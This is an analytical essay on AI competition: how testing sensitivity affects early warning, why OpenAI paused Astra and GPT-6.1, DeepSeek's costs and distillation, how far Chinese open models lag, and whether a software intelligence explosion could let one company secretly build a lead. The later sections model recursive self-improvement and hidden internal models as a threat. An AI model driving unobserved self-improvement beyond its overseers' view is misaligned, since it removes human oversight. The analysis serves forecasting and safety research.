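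Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what weaker testing costs. They name competition between companies as one of two main reasons that tests fail to give early warning, the other being uncertainty about how capabilities will develop. In the simplest version of their model, tests have a constant sensitivity, *k*, and the AI system has passed a danger threshold by a distance *d*:

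chance that the tests detect it = 1 − exp(−*kd*)

With a sensitivity of 2, tests have an 86 percent chance of detecting a system that is one unit past the threshold. If a company halves its testing and this halves the sensitivity, the chance falls to 63 percent. The system would have to be two units past the threshold before the weaker tests were as likely to detect it. The warning therefore comes later in terms of capability, and the faster capabilities grow, the less time this leaves to respond. (The sensitivities are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for the real companies.)

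### What caused the restraint

No published study has isolated the effect of visible compute on how much safety work companies do. In its August account, OpenAI attributed the pause to the test results for Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It did not mention rivals' data centres, but executives may not give all their reasons in public.

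Customers' preferences may be enough to explain the GPT-6.1 decision. Businesses don't want a model that opens their applications without permission, so OpenAI might have withheld such a model even if it had no competitors. Liability similarly gives a company a reason to prevent its model from damaging someone else's systems. Neither gives it as strong a reason to prevent a disaster whose victims are mostly strangers, such as a biological weapons attack.

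Concerns about reputation and pressure from staff are also consistent with the timing. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident showed how urgent they were. According to Siddiqui, former researchers' warnings had spread widely by September and employees had resigned. At a staff meeting that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies.

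A joint pause may be illegal, or at least look risky to company lawyers, because competitors who agree to hold back products are restricting output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies from cooperating on safety. The lack of an agreement is therefore weak evidence that the companies prefer to race.

Governments were pressing companies directly. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). In August OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it would delay Astra, according to a White House official (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 decision the day before AI executives were due to meet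 President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Laws may also affect whether companies keep their promises. GovAI notes that rules in California, New York and the European Union built on the companies' voluntary policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices matched the Californian and European requirements. A company that ignores its published policy may now have to answer to a regulator as well as to its critics.

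All these pressures grew at about the same time, so the dates alone can't separate their effects. Test results and the security incident have the best direct support, because OpenAI named them. Government pressure is well documented, but there is no record of officials asking OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1. The evidence for visible compute is the weakest. The explanations lead to different predictions, which researchers could test with enough cases.

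| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Rivals' new compute is visible and slow to arrive | Companies test for longer when a rival's data centre falls behind schedule, and for less time when a rival unexpectedly rents chips |
| A company's own chips are scarce | Releases slip when demand exceeds capacity, but safety tests get fewer chips too |
| Customers and liability | Companies delay more readily over dangers to customers than over dangers to strangers |
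| Reputation and staff | Delays follow publicised incidents and resignations |
| Government | Companies change their practices when a law takes effect or an official asks, and companies beyond that government's reach don't |

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX in May 2026 was close to a natural experiment for the first row. The rented chips arrived far sooner than anyone watching Anthropic's building sites could have expected. If rivals had been relying on long lead times to protect them, the deal should have made them hurry. Instead, OpenAI paused training three months later. One case can't settle the matter, especially since the Astra results and the Hugging Face incident came between the deal and the pause. OpenAI might also have paused for longer if Anthropic had still been short of chips.

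A better test would need internal records showing when testing began and ended, who asked for more time, and what executives believed at the time about their rivals' compute. Anthropic may eventually publish similar information. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model partly because competitors' models are also dangerous, its policy requires it to explain in a risk report what it knew about those competitors and how the comparison affected its assessment.

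## DeepSeek and the companies that keep up with less computing power

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks. DeepSeek reported that the final training run had cost less than $6 million, at a time when American companies were planning data centres that would cost billions. The restraint argument depends on the assumption that a large lead requires much more compute than rivals have. If a rival can catch up this cheaply, extra compute may not give a company much of a lead.

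### What the $6 million paid for

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that bought 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021, before the United States restricted exports. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with the export rules. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million chip-hours for the training, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That much computing takes about 57 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips.

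The same report states that the sum leaves out earlier research and trial experiments. The sum also leaves out salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a newsletter from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares quoting the sum as V3's total cost to mistaking one item on a bill of materials for the cost of the whole product. Other estimates include many more expenses.

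| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | Rent for V3's final training run | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Over $500 million | Hardware bought over the company's history | Patel and colleagues |
| About $1 billion | 50,000 Nvidia chips that DeepSeek reportedly had | Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* |
| About $1.6 billion | All servers | Patel and colleagues |

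The comparison with American costs was misleading too. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered a better model than V3, for a few tens of millions of dollars. By his estimate, the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two in compute behind those models, so an eighth of the cost would have been normal. Amodei ran a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's efficiency. But Patel and colleagues also thought the cost was in line with the trend, and that the surprise was a Chinese company getting there first.

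On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which was built on V3 and worked through problems step by step, like OpenAI's o1. A week later DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), and Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value in one day. Investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. Amodei found their reaction baffling, because companies had always spent such savings on training better models. H100 rental prices were already rising.

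American officials later targeted the methods Chinese companies had used to stay close to their American rivals. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) mentions a White House memo on the copying of American models. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to extend export controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely in foreign data centres, though the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

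### Counting a rival's chips and knowing what they can do

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, a small part of its total stock. Patel and colleagues put that stock, which DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, at around 50,000 chips of the same generation, or about 24 times as many. Amodei overestimated DeepSeek's computing power when he said in interviews that it had 50,000 H100s. He later corrected himself because the reports described a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s, which are less efficient for training. Patel and colleagues thought only about 10,000 were H100s.

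Even with a correct count of DeepSeek's chips, outsiders would still have been unsure what the company could do with them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse. A rival that knew DeepSeek was training V3 on 2,048 chips, but assumed it was no more efficient than Meta, would have expected a model of that quality to take 627 days instead of the 57 it took.

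These two mistakes need different remedies. Better intelligence about shipments and buildings could in principle correct a mistaken chip count. That would have been hard in this case, because a cluster of 2,048 chips would draw only about 4.4 megawatts even at Colossus 2's power per chip, far less than the sites that Epoch AI tracks. Chinese companies may also use chips outside China. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their main models on American chips in South-East Asia.

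Outsiders could correct their view of DeepSeek's efficiency because the company published its methods with the model. A more secretive company could have hidden the same elevenfold saving for months.

### Three ways to make up for fewer chips

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI describes three ways a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could compete. It can innovate faster, copy the leader's methods, or train on the outputs of the leader's models.

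Each route helps the follower catch up only if it benefits the follower more than the leader. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10. If both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, they have the equivalent of 200 and 20, and the leader still has ten times as much. If only the follower can use the method, the leader has five times as much.

Only faster innovation could, by itself, put a company that is behind into the lead. A shortage of chips forces researchers to use them more efficiently, and DeepSeek's most admired invention, multi-head latent attention, reduced the memory a model needs for a long conversation by about 93 percent. But testing new methods also takes compute, and some methods save more at larger scale. The companies with the most compute also produced most of the field's biggest advances, including the reasoning models that DeepSeek imitated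 with R1. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the problem but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

Companies can quickly copy a rival's methods by reading published papers, hearing gossip and hiring away researchers, but their competitors can usually do the same. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Epoch estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Even with perfect knowledge of a rival's method, a follower would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader moves on. Leaders also copy followers. Patel and colleagues expected Western companies to adopt DeepSeek's published improvements "almost immediately", which would have left the ratio of effective compute roughly unchanged.

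The third route is usually called distillation. Strictly, this means training a smaller model to reproduce the probabilities that a stronger model gives to every possible next word, but companies also use the term for training on the text the stronger model writes. It takes little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from R1 to train smaller models to reason. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, while a smaller model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

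Distillation favours the follower because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch guesses that it can reduce the compute a company needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models may do well on familiar tests and worse elsewhere. A follower still needs its own reinforcement learning to become good at a wide range of tasks.

It is unclear how much Chinese companies depend on distillation. Anthropic accuses them of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' outputs, and Epoch calculates that MiniMax could have gathered about 100 billion tokens this way. Moonshot AI attributes its Kimi K3 model mainly to original design. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, disproves the charge that Chinese models are all copies, because Moonshot made the improvements after American companies had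 tightened their defences. The timing is some evidence for this, but Moonshot could have used data it already had. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports Moonshot's explanation that the new model received much more reinforcement learning than K3, which would be an improvement Moonshot made itself.

### How the same efficiency gain helps followers and leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the leader, can get more capability for the same money.

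Figures from Amodei's essay can illustrate both. He supposes that a model costing $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, and that each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. The table shows what happens when training becomes ten times as efficient for everyone.

| Training budget | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | 40% |
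| $10 million | 40% | 60% |
| $100 million | 60% | 80% |

The cost of solving 60 percent of tasks falls from $100 million to $10 million, so the middle developer can now do what only the leader could do before. But the leader now solves 80 percent, so it is still 20 points ahead. If distillation gives the middle developer a further threefold gain that the leader can't use, the middle developer reaches about 70 percent and the gap halves.

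The same reasoning can turn a compute gap into a time lag. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, a tenfold improvement takes 20 months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore be 20 months behind. If both companies also triple their budgets every year, the leader passes each level of capability sooner and the lag is shorter.

| The follower's position | Lag with constant budgets | Lag if budgets triple every year |
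|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's compute | 20 months | 11 months |
| The same, with a threefold gain from distillation | 10 months | 6 months |

This fits what Amodei wrote about DeepSeek. He guessed that the leading American companies had two to three times as many chips, which implies a lag of 6 to 10 months with constant budgets. His separate estimate, from the quality of the models, was 7 to 10 months. On these figures DeepSeek did about as well as its chips would predict. (Both estimates are his, and DeepSeek's H20s would make the true gap in training compute larger.)

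Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone has equal access to efficiency gains and that extra performance stays valuable. A leader loses its advantage if performance on a task has a ceiling. Software could recognise handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, and a company with ten times the computing power can't do much better than that.

A ceiling can also result from how performance is measured. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that models converge in the long run on any score with an upper limit, even if the leader's compute grows exponentially faster. For example, a follower might succeed 90 percent of the time and a leader 99 percent, and later they might reach 99 and 99.9 percent. The gap has shrunk from 9 points to 0.9, but the leader still makes only a tenth as many mistakes, so the follower has not caught up for a customer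 who needs long chains of work without an error.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

By December 2026 the strongest Chinese model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run it, was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337 on an index of general ability, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that an American company had released a model with the same score as Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days before December 3.

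Dborin's essay *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on that date. But the gap between open models and the frontier has no steady trend, because it grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published its model's weights on November 4.

Other measurements give longer lags. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. Epoch AI (2026) averaged the lag of the best open models from January to May, and its *Open-weight models* lists a later result for hacking ability.

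| Date | Model | Lag behind the American frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 130 days | Raschka |
| January–May 2026 | Best open models, on average | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 95 days | Raschka |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI (hacking only) | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |

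A model's ranking depends heavily on the choice of test. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when the model came out on October 23, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and only 3 behind Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index that gives 60 percent of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell to 46 points, 12 behind Claude Opus 5.5 and 11 behind GPT-6 Astra.

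Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, which would explain the fall. The new index also tests different skills, so privacy may not be the only cause. But *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 tests, finds a similar pattern, with lags of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. The private lags are close to the 11 months that a tenfold compute gap would produce without distillation, while the shorter public lags would require distillation or some other exclusive gain.

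*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the latest American models. K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

### Whether compute still decides the order

On one reading of this record, compute still predicts who leads. Anthropic and OpenAI have the top five models on the new index, and no Chinese company has overtaken them in general ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* blames most claims of superior Chinese efficiency on miscounted chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, attributes DeepSeek's success to buying many chips just before the controls took effect, and expects such successes to become rarer.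 The head of Zhipu AI has said that the gap with America may be widening.

But compute only roughly predicts how companies rank. Amazon has far more compute than Moonshot, yet Raschka found that Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in December, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, found it "surprising" that closed models' lead had not grown, given how much more compute their developers had.

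Followers may instead stay close enough to keep the leaders racing. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5, so a leader that stops improving could soon struggle to justify its prices. Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. After K3 came out in July, Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, said in an interview in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that American laboratories were "clearly worried", and cited their lobbying against open models. Anthropic warns that a neck-and-neck race with China would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures. It wants tighter export controls to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would also benefit its business.

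Both readings can be true, because compute can determine which company is ahead while copying affects the size of its lead. The size of the lead matters more to the restraint argument than which company holds it. A two-week pause like OpenAI's in August would use up 15 percent of a 93-day lead, but only about 5 percent of a nine-month one. An executive who looks at public tests will therefore feel much less free to pause than one who looks at private tests.

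There is no direct evidence that DeepSeek made American companies cut safety work. Reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews appeared three months after R1, but they described a change since GPT-4, which R1 could not have caused. Companies behind the leaders do not always neglect safety, either. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working cyberattacks before it released the weights.

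A leader's fear that a follower will catch up also depends on how the follower keeps pace. If Moonshot relies on the outputs of American models, a pause by all the American leaders would slow Moonshot too. If it relies on its own inventions, it would keep advancing. The leaders can't easily tell which is true. They have a simple defence against distillation (training on another model's outputs), which is to keep their strongest models private or offer them only to selected customers. Followers then can't copy a private model, but the leader can still use it for research. Outsiders also know less about how far ahead the leader is.

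## Whether software progress can outrun hardware

A company that keeps its strongest model private can still use it to develop the next one. The model writes code, runs experiments and finds ways to train with less compute. The company uses the saved compute to train a better model, which does the same work faster. This is recursive self-improvement, and the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that it would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress would keep accelerating without any new chips.

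If a company gained a large lead through better software alone, rivals watching for new data centres would see nothing unusual. Whether software alone could produce such a lead depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next and how much AI research depends on chips.

### When progress feeds itself

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the feedback with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. In their basic model, a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency affects the size of the next year's improvement in two ways.

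One effect is direct, because past discoveries make further discoveries easier or harder. Its elasticity is *s*. The other effect runs through the models. Better algorithms raise AI capabilities by *c* percent, and each extra 1 percent of capability raises the yearly improvement by *d* percent, so this loop adds *c* × *d*. Elasticities multiply along a loop, and separate loops add up:

total elasticity = *s* + *c* × *d*

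Acceleration sustains itself when this total is above 1. The growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the level of efficiency already reached, so it stays the same if a 1 percent higher level makes the yearly improvement 1 percent larger. If the improvement rises by more than 1 percent, growth speeds up, which raises the level further. If it rises by less than 1 percent, growth slows unless the company adds researchers or chips.

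Suppose *s* is 0.4, *c* is 0.5 and *d* is 1. The total is 0.9, and each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 7 percent. If models become more useful to researchers and *d* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 7 percent. AI could do all of the research without causing an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

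Cunningham and colleagues also consider loops in which better models earn money that pays for more chips. Those loops are slower and require construction, which rivals have a chance of seeing.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues split *d* into two parts. Capability raises research effort by *u*, and research effort raises the yearly improvement by *e*, so *d* = *e* × *u*. Subtracting *s* from both sides of the condition and dividing by 1 − *s* gives

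[*e* / (1 − *s*)] × *u* × *c* > 1

The term in square brackets is the return to research, which they estimate from past growth rates. When efficiency grows at a steady rate *G*, the yearly improvement also grows at *G*. If research inputs grow at a rate *R*, then *G* = *sG* + *eR*, so the return to research equals *G*/*R*. They assume that efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return 1.

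The measure of capability here is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows 2.7-fold, so *c* is 6.5. The condition then requires *u* to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 percent more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

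The actual gain is estimated at about 9 percent per point, compounded. The estimate comes from a survey in which Anthropic staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when its benefit to engineers was still unclear. At 15 percent per point, the staff would have become roughly ten times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and research also needs chips, so making staff four times as productive doesn't quadruple research effort. But the 9 percent figure is an average over more than a year in which the models became much more useful, so the gain at the end of that period could be larger.

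The 15 percent threshold is just as uncertain. The table gives the threshold for other growth rates of algorithmic efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues mention, assuming research inputs still triple every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.55-fold (from the 700-fold gain since 2019) | 0.85 | 18% |
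| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 10-fold (the highest estimate they cite) | 2.10 | 7% |

At the highest growth rate, a gain of 9 percent would be enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

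Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR, and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration is therefore weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, and it gives no reason to think it won't begin soon.

An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that take ten hours each, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second ten times faster cuts the total from 20 hours to 11, but no further improvement to the second can bring the total below 10. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but made little progress once spending on a run reached a few thousand dollars.

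### Ideas and experiments

AI could give a company a million new research ideas, but the company would still need chips to test them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls this the best objection to such an explosion.

The objection is strong if thinking is a poor substitute for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which shows how far a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing experiments better. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed supply of experiments caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are.

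Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They compared research compute per employee with wages and the price of compute.

Counting compute in the ordinary way gave an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58, suggesting that they are good substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when the measure was instead the number of experiments at the scale of the largest models, which need more compute every year. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

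A hypothetical case shows how the same spending can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a frontier training run comes to need 100 times as much compute. In response, a company gives each researcher 100 times as much compute.

| | Counting compute | Counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit | Falls tenfold | Rises tenfold |
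| Units per researcher | Rise 100-fold | Stay the same |
| Implied elasticity of substitution | 2 | 0 |

In the first column, the company bought far more compute after its price fell, which suggests that it could easily use compute in place of people. In the second, it kept buying experiments even though they had become much more expensive, which suggests that it couldn't do without them.

Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption also fixes the number of frontier experiments each company could run, so the second result comes partly from it. The estimates would be the same with any other constant share, but they could change if the share varied over time. The headcounts include staff who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements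 and similar sources.

Controlling for the size of training runs made a large difference, which favours the second approach, because it should have made none if counting compute were the right method. But researchers don't have to test every idea at full scale. If a run with a thousandth of the compute gives reliable results, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. To escape the bottleneck, researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests as the largest models grew.

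### Improvements that need larger models

Even an idea that needs no testing may need a lot of compute to be worth using. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without various inventions from the previous decade. Most saved about the same proportion of compute at every model size tested, and together these inventions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

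The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, grew as the target got harder. Compared with an older design called the LSTM, it needed about an eighth of the compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to the largest models of 2023. They attributed 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, two changes whose benefits depend on scale.

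If future progress is similar, a company that stops adding chips will find fewer improvements. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further does nothing until the company gets more compute.

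These results may overstate how much an explosion would need new chips. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the large models of 2023, and the study leaves out reasoning models. A company with a huge stock of compute could also use a new design at large scale immediately. And developers may have found inventions that suit large models because they expected to build larger ones. With a fixed stock, they might look for different improvements. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the argument for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence for it shaky.

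### How fast an explosion could be

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion differ largely in how they treat these bottlenecks. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates progress after AI has taken over all AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether recent trends are fast enough for acceleration to sustain itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates how quickly progress could accelerate under full automation. Its 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

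| Source | Result | Compute for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | About a 60% chance that more than three years of progress fit into one, and 20% for more than ten | Fixed, but extra AI researchers partly make up for it |
| Tadepalli | An explosion in 49% of simulations | Left out |
| Chan and colleagues | Progress ten times as fast after about a year and a half | Left out of the calculation |

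Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, multiplying research labour by 900. It expects software progress to speed up only about eightfold at first, because compute for experiments stays the same and researchers duplicate one another's work. Whether progress then accelerates further depends on the return to research, which Forethought puts between 0.4 and 3.6.

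Forethought assumes that the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If the true value is close to zero, the 60 percent forecast is much too high. Forethought also assumes that the company never pauses to check that its systems are safe, so the forecast is for a company that is racing. Forethought has little confidence in the specific numbers.

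Tadepalli's simulations show that an explosion needs two kinds of progress. AI has to learn to do more kinds of research task, or the tasks left for humans will limit overall progress. It also has to do each task with less compute, or a company with a fixed number of chips will have too few AI researchers for all the tasks. He finds that the first kind of progress is probably fast enough and the second is borderline, with a return of 1.07 where an explosion needs at least 1. No explosion happened in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, while 85 percent of the fifth where it grew fastest had one. Across all simulations the share was 49 percent, which Tadepalli warns against reading as a probability.

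Training also takes time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that capability can't grow without limit by a particular date unless the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. But companies can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, and even a few large steps a year could give one of them a big lead.

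### A lead with no new chips

One company's lead could become large well before software progress is fast enough to be called an explosion. In a hypothetical example, two companies have equal compute stocks and buy no more chips. Both improve their algorithms 2.55-fold a year, the average rate behind the 700-fold gain from 2019 to 2026. One company then secretly uses AI to double its exponential growth rate, so its algorithms become 2.55² = 6.5 times as efficient each year.

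| Months since the change | Efficiency gain at the normal rate | Efficiency gain at the doubled rate | Lead in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 | 1.6-fold | 2.55-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 12 | 2.55-fold | 6.5-fold | 2.55-fold |
| 16 | 3.5-fold | 12.1-fold | 3.5-fold |

After six months the faster company has about 1.6 times its rival's effective compute. If each company owns the equivalent of a million H100s, the rival would need another 600,000 to catch up, which would cost about $19 billion at Abilene's prices. Abilene's first building took 16 months to open. By then the lead would have grown to 3.5-fold, though the companies would still seem level to anyone comparing their data centres.

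The result depends heavily on whether efficiency can keep growing without new chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that 12 percent of progress was independent of scale. In a pessimistic case where only that part continues, doubling its rate would give the faster company a lead of only about 6 percent after six months. This estimate is crude because their figure covers different years and a different measure of efficiency. The example also assumes that research can go twice as fast on the same number of chips. If the company has to take chips from its customers, its rivals might notice the worse service.

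### Whether a follower could use the leader's model

A leading AI company may sell its rivals access to the model that helps its own research most. Suppose the company trains a model that helps to build a second, which helps to build a third. If it sells access to the third, a follower can use it to build a fourth without having developed the first three. The follower would save most of the research costs and could take the lead.

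In the six-month example, access to the leader's model would let the follower do research as fast as the leader. That alone wouldn't close the 1.6-fold gap, because the leader would still have better algorithms and would keep improving them at the same speed. The follower would catch up only if it could copy those algorithms, train on the model's outputs, or progress faster because it still had easy discoveries left to make.

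The leader can prevent much of this by widening its internal gap, the difference between the models it releases and the stronger ones it uses privately. It can sell a weaker general model, or one that excels at a narrow task. It can also limit how much each customer uses, since doing AI research with a rented model may take a lot of computing power. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of some of its models so that competitors can't train on it. None of these measures helps if someone steals the model.

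Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. He is probably right if leaders keep their best models to themselves, because the follower's tools would then improve more slowly than the leader's. If leaders have to sell their best models to pay for their chips, a secret sprint would gain them less, and the follower would provide some of the restraint that the restraint argument expects from visible compute.

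### What happens to each premise

The first premise, that a large lead takes much more compute than rivals have, would fail if research by AI could replace experiments and the feedback loops added up to more than 1. Compute stocks would then be a poor guide to who was ahead. They remain informative if progress needs experiments at the frontier, or improvements that work only at larger scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes 80 to 90 percent of the very best models' performance to compute. But even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The study covers models only up to March 2025, before AI was doing much of the research.

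Chips would also limit the number of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of expert research. Once AI could match human experts at similar running costs, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. A company with twice the chips could run twice as many. A large difference in compute would therefore still suggest which company was ahead during a software intelligence explosion, but equal numbers of chips would not show that two companies were equally advanced, because one might have automated its research months earlier.

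None of these results makes data centres faster to build, so the second premise still holds. If experiments limit software progress, slow construction holds back software as well as hardware, and the premise matters more than before. If they don't, construction delays no longer protect anyone. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months, roughly the time it took to open the first building at Abilene.

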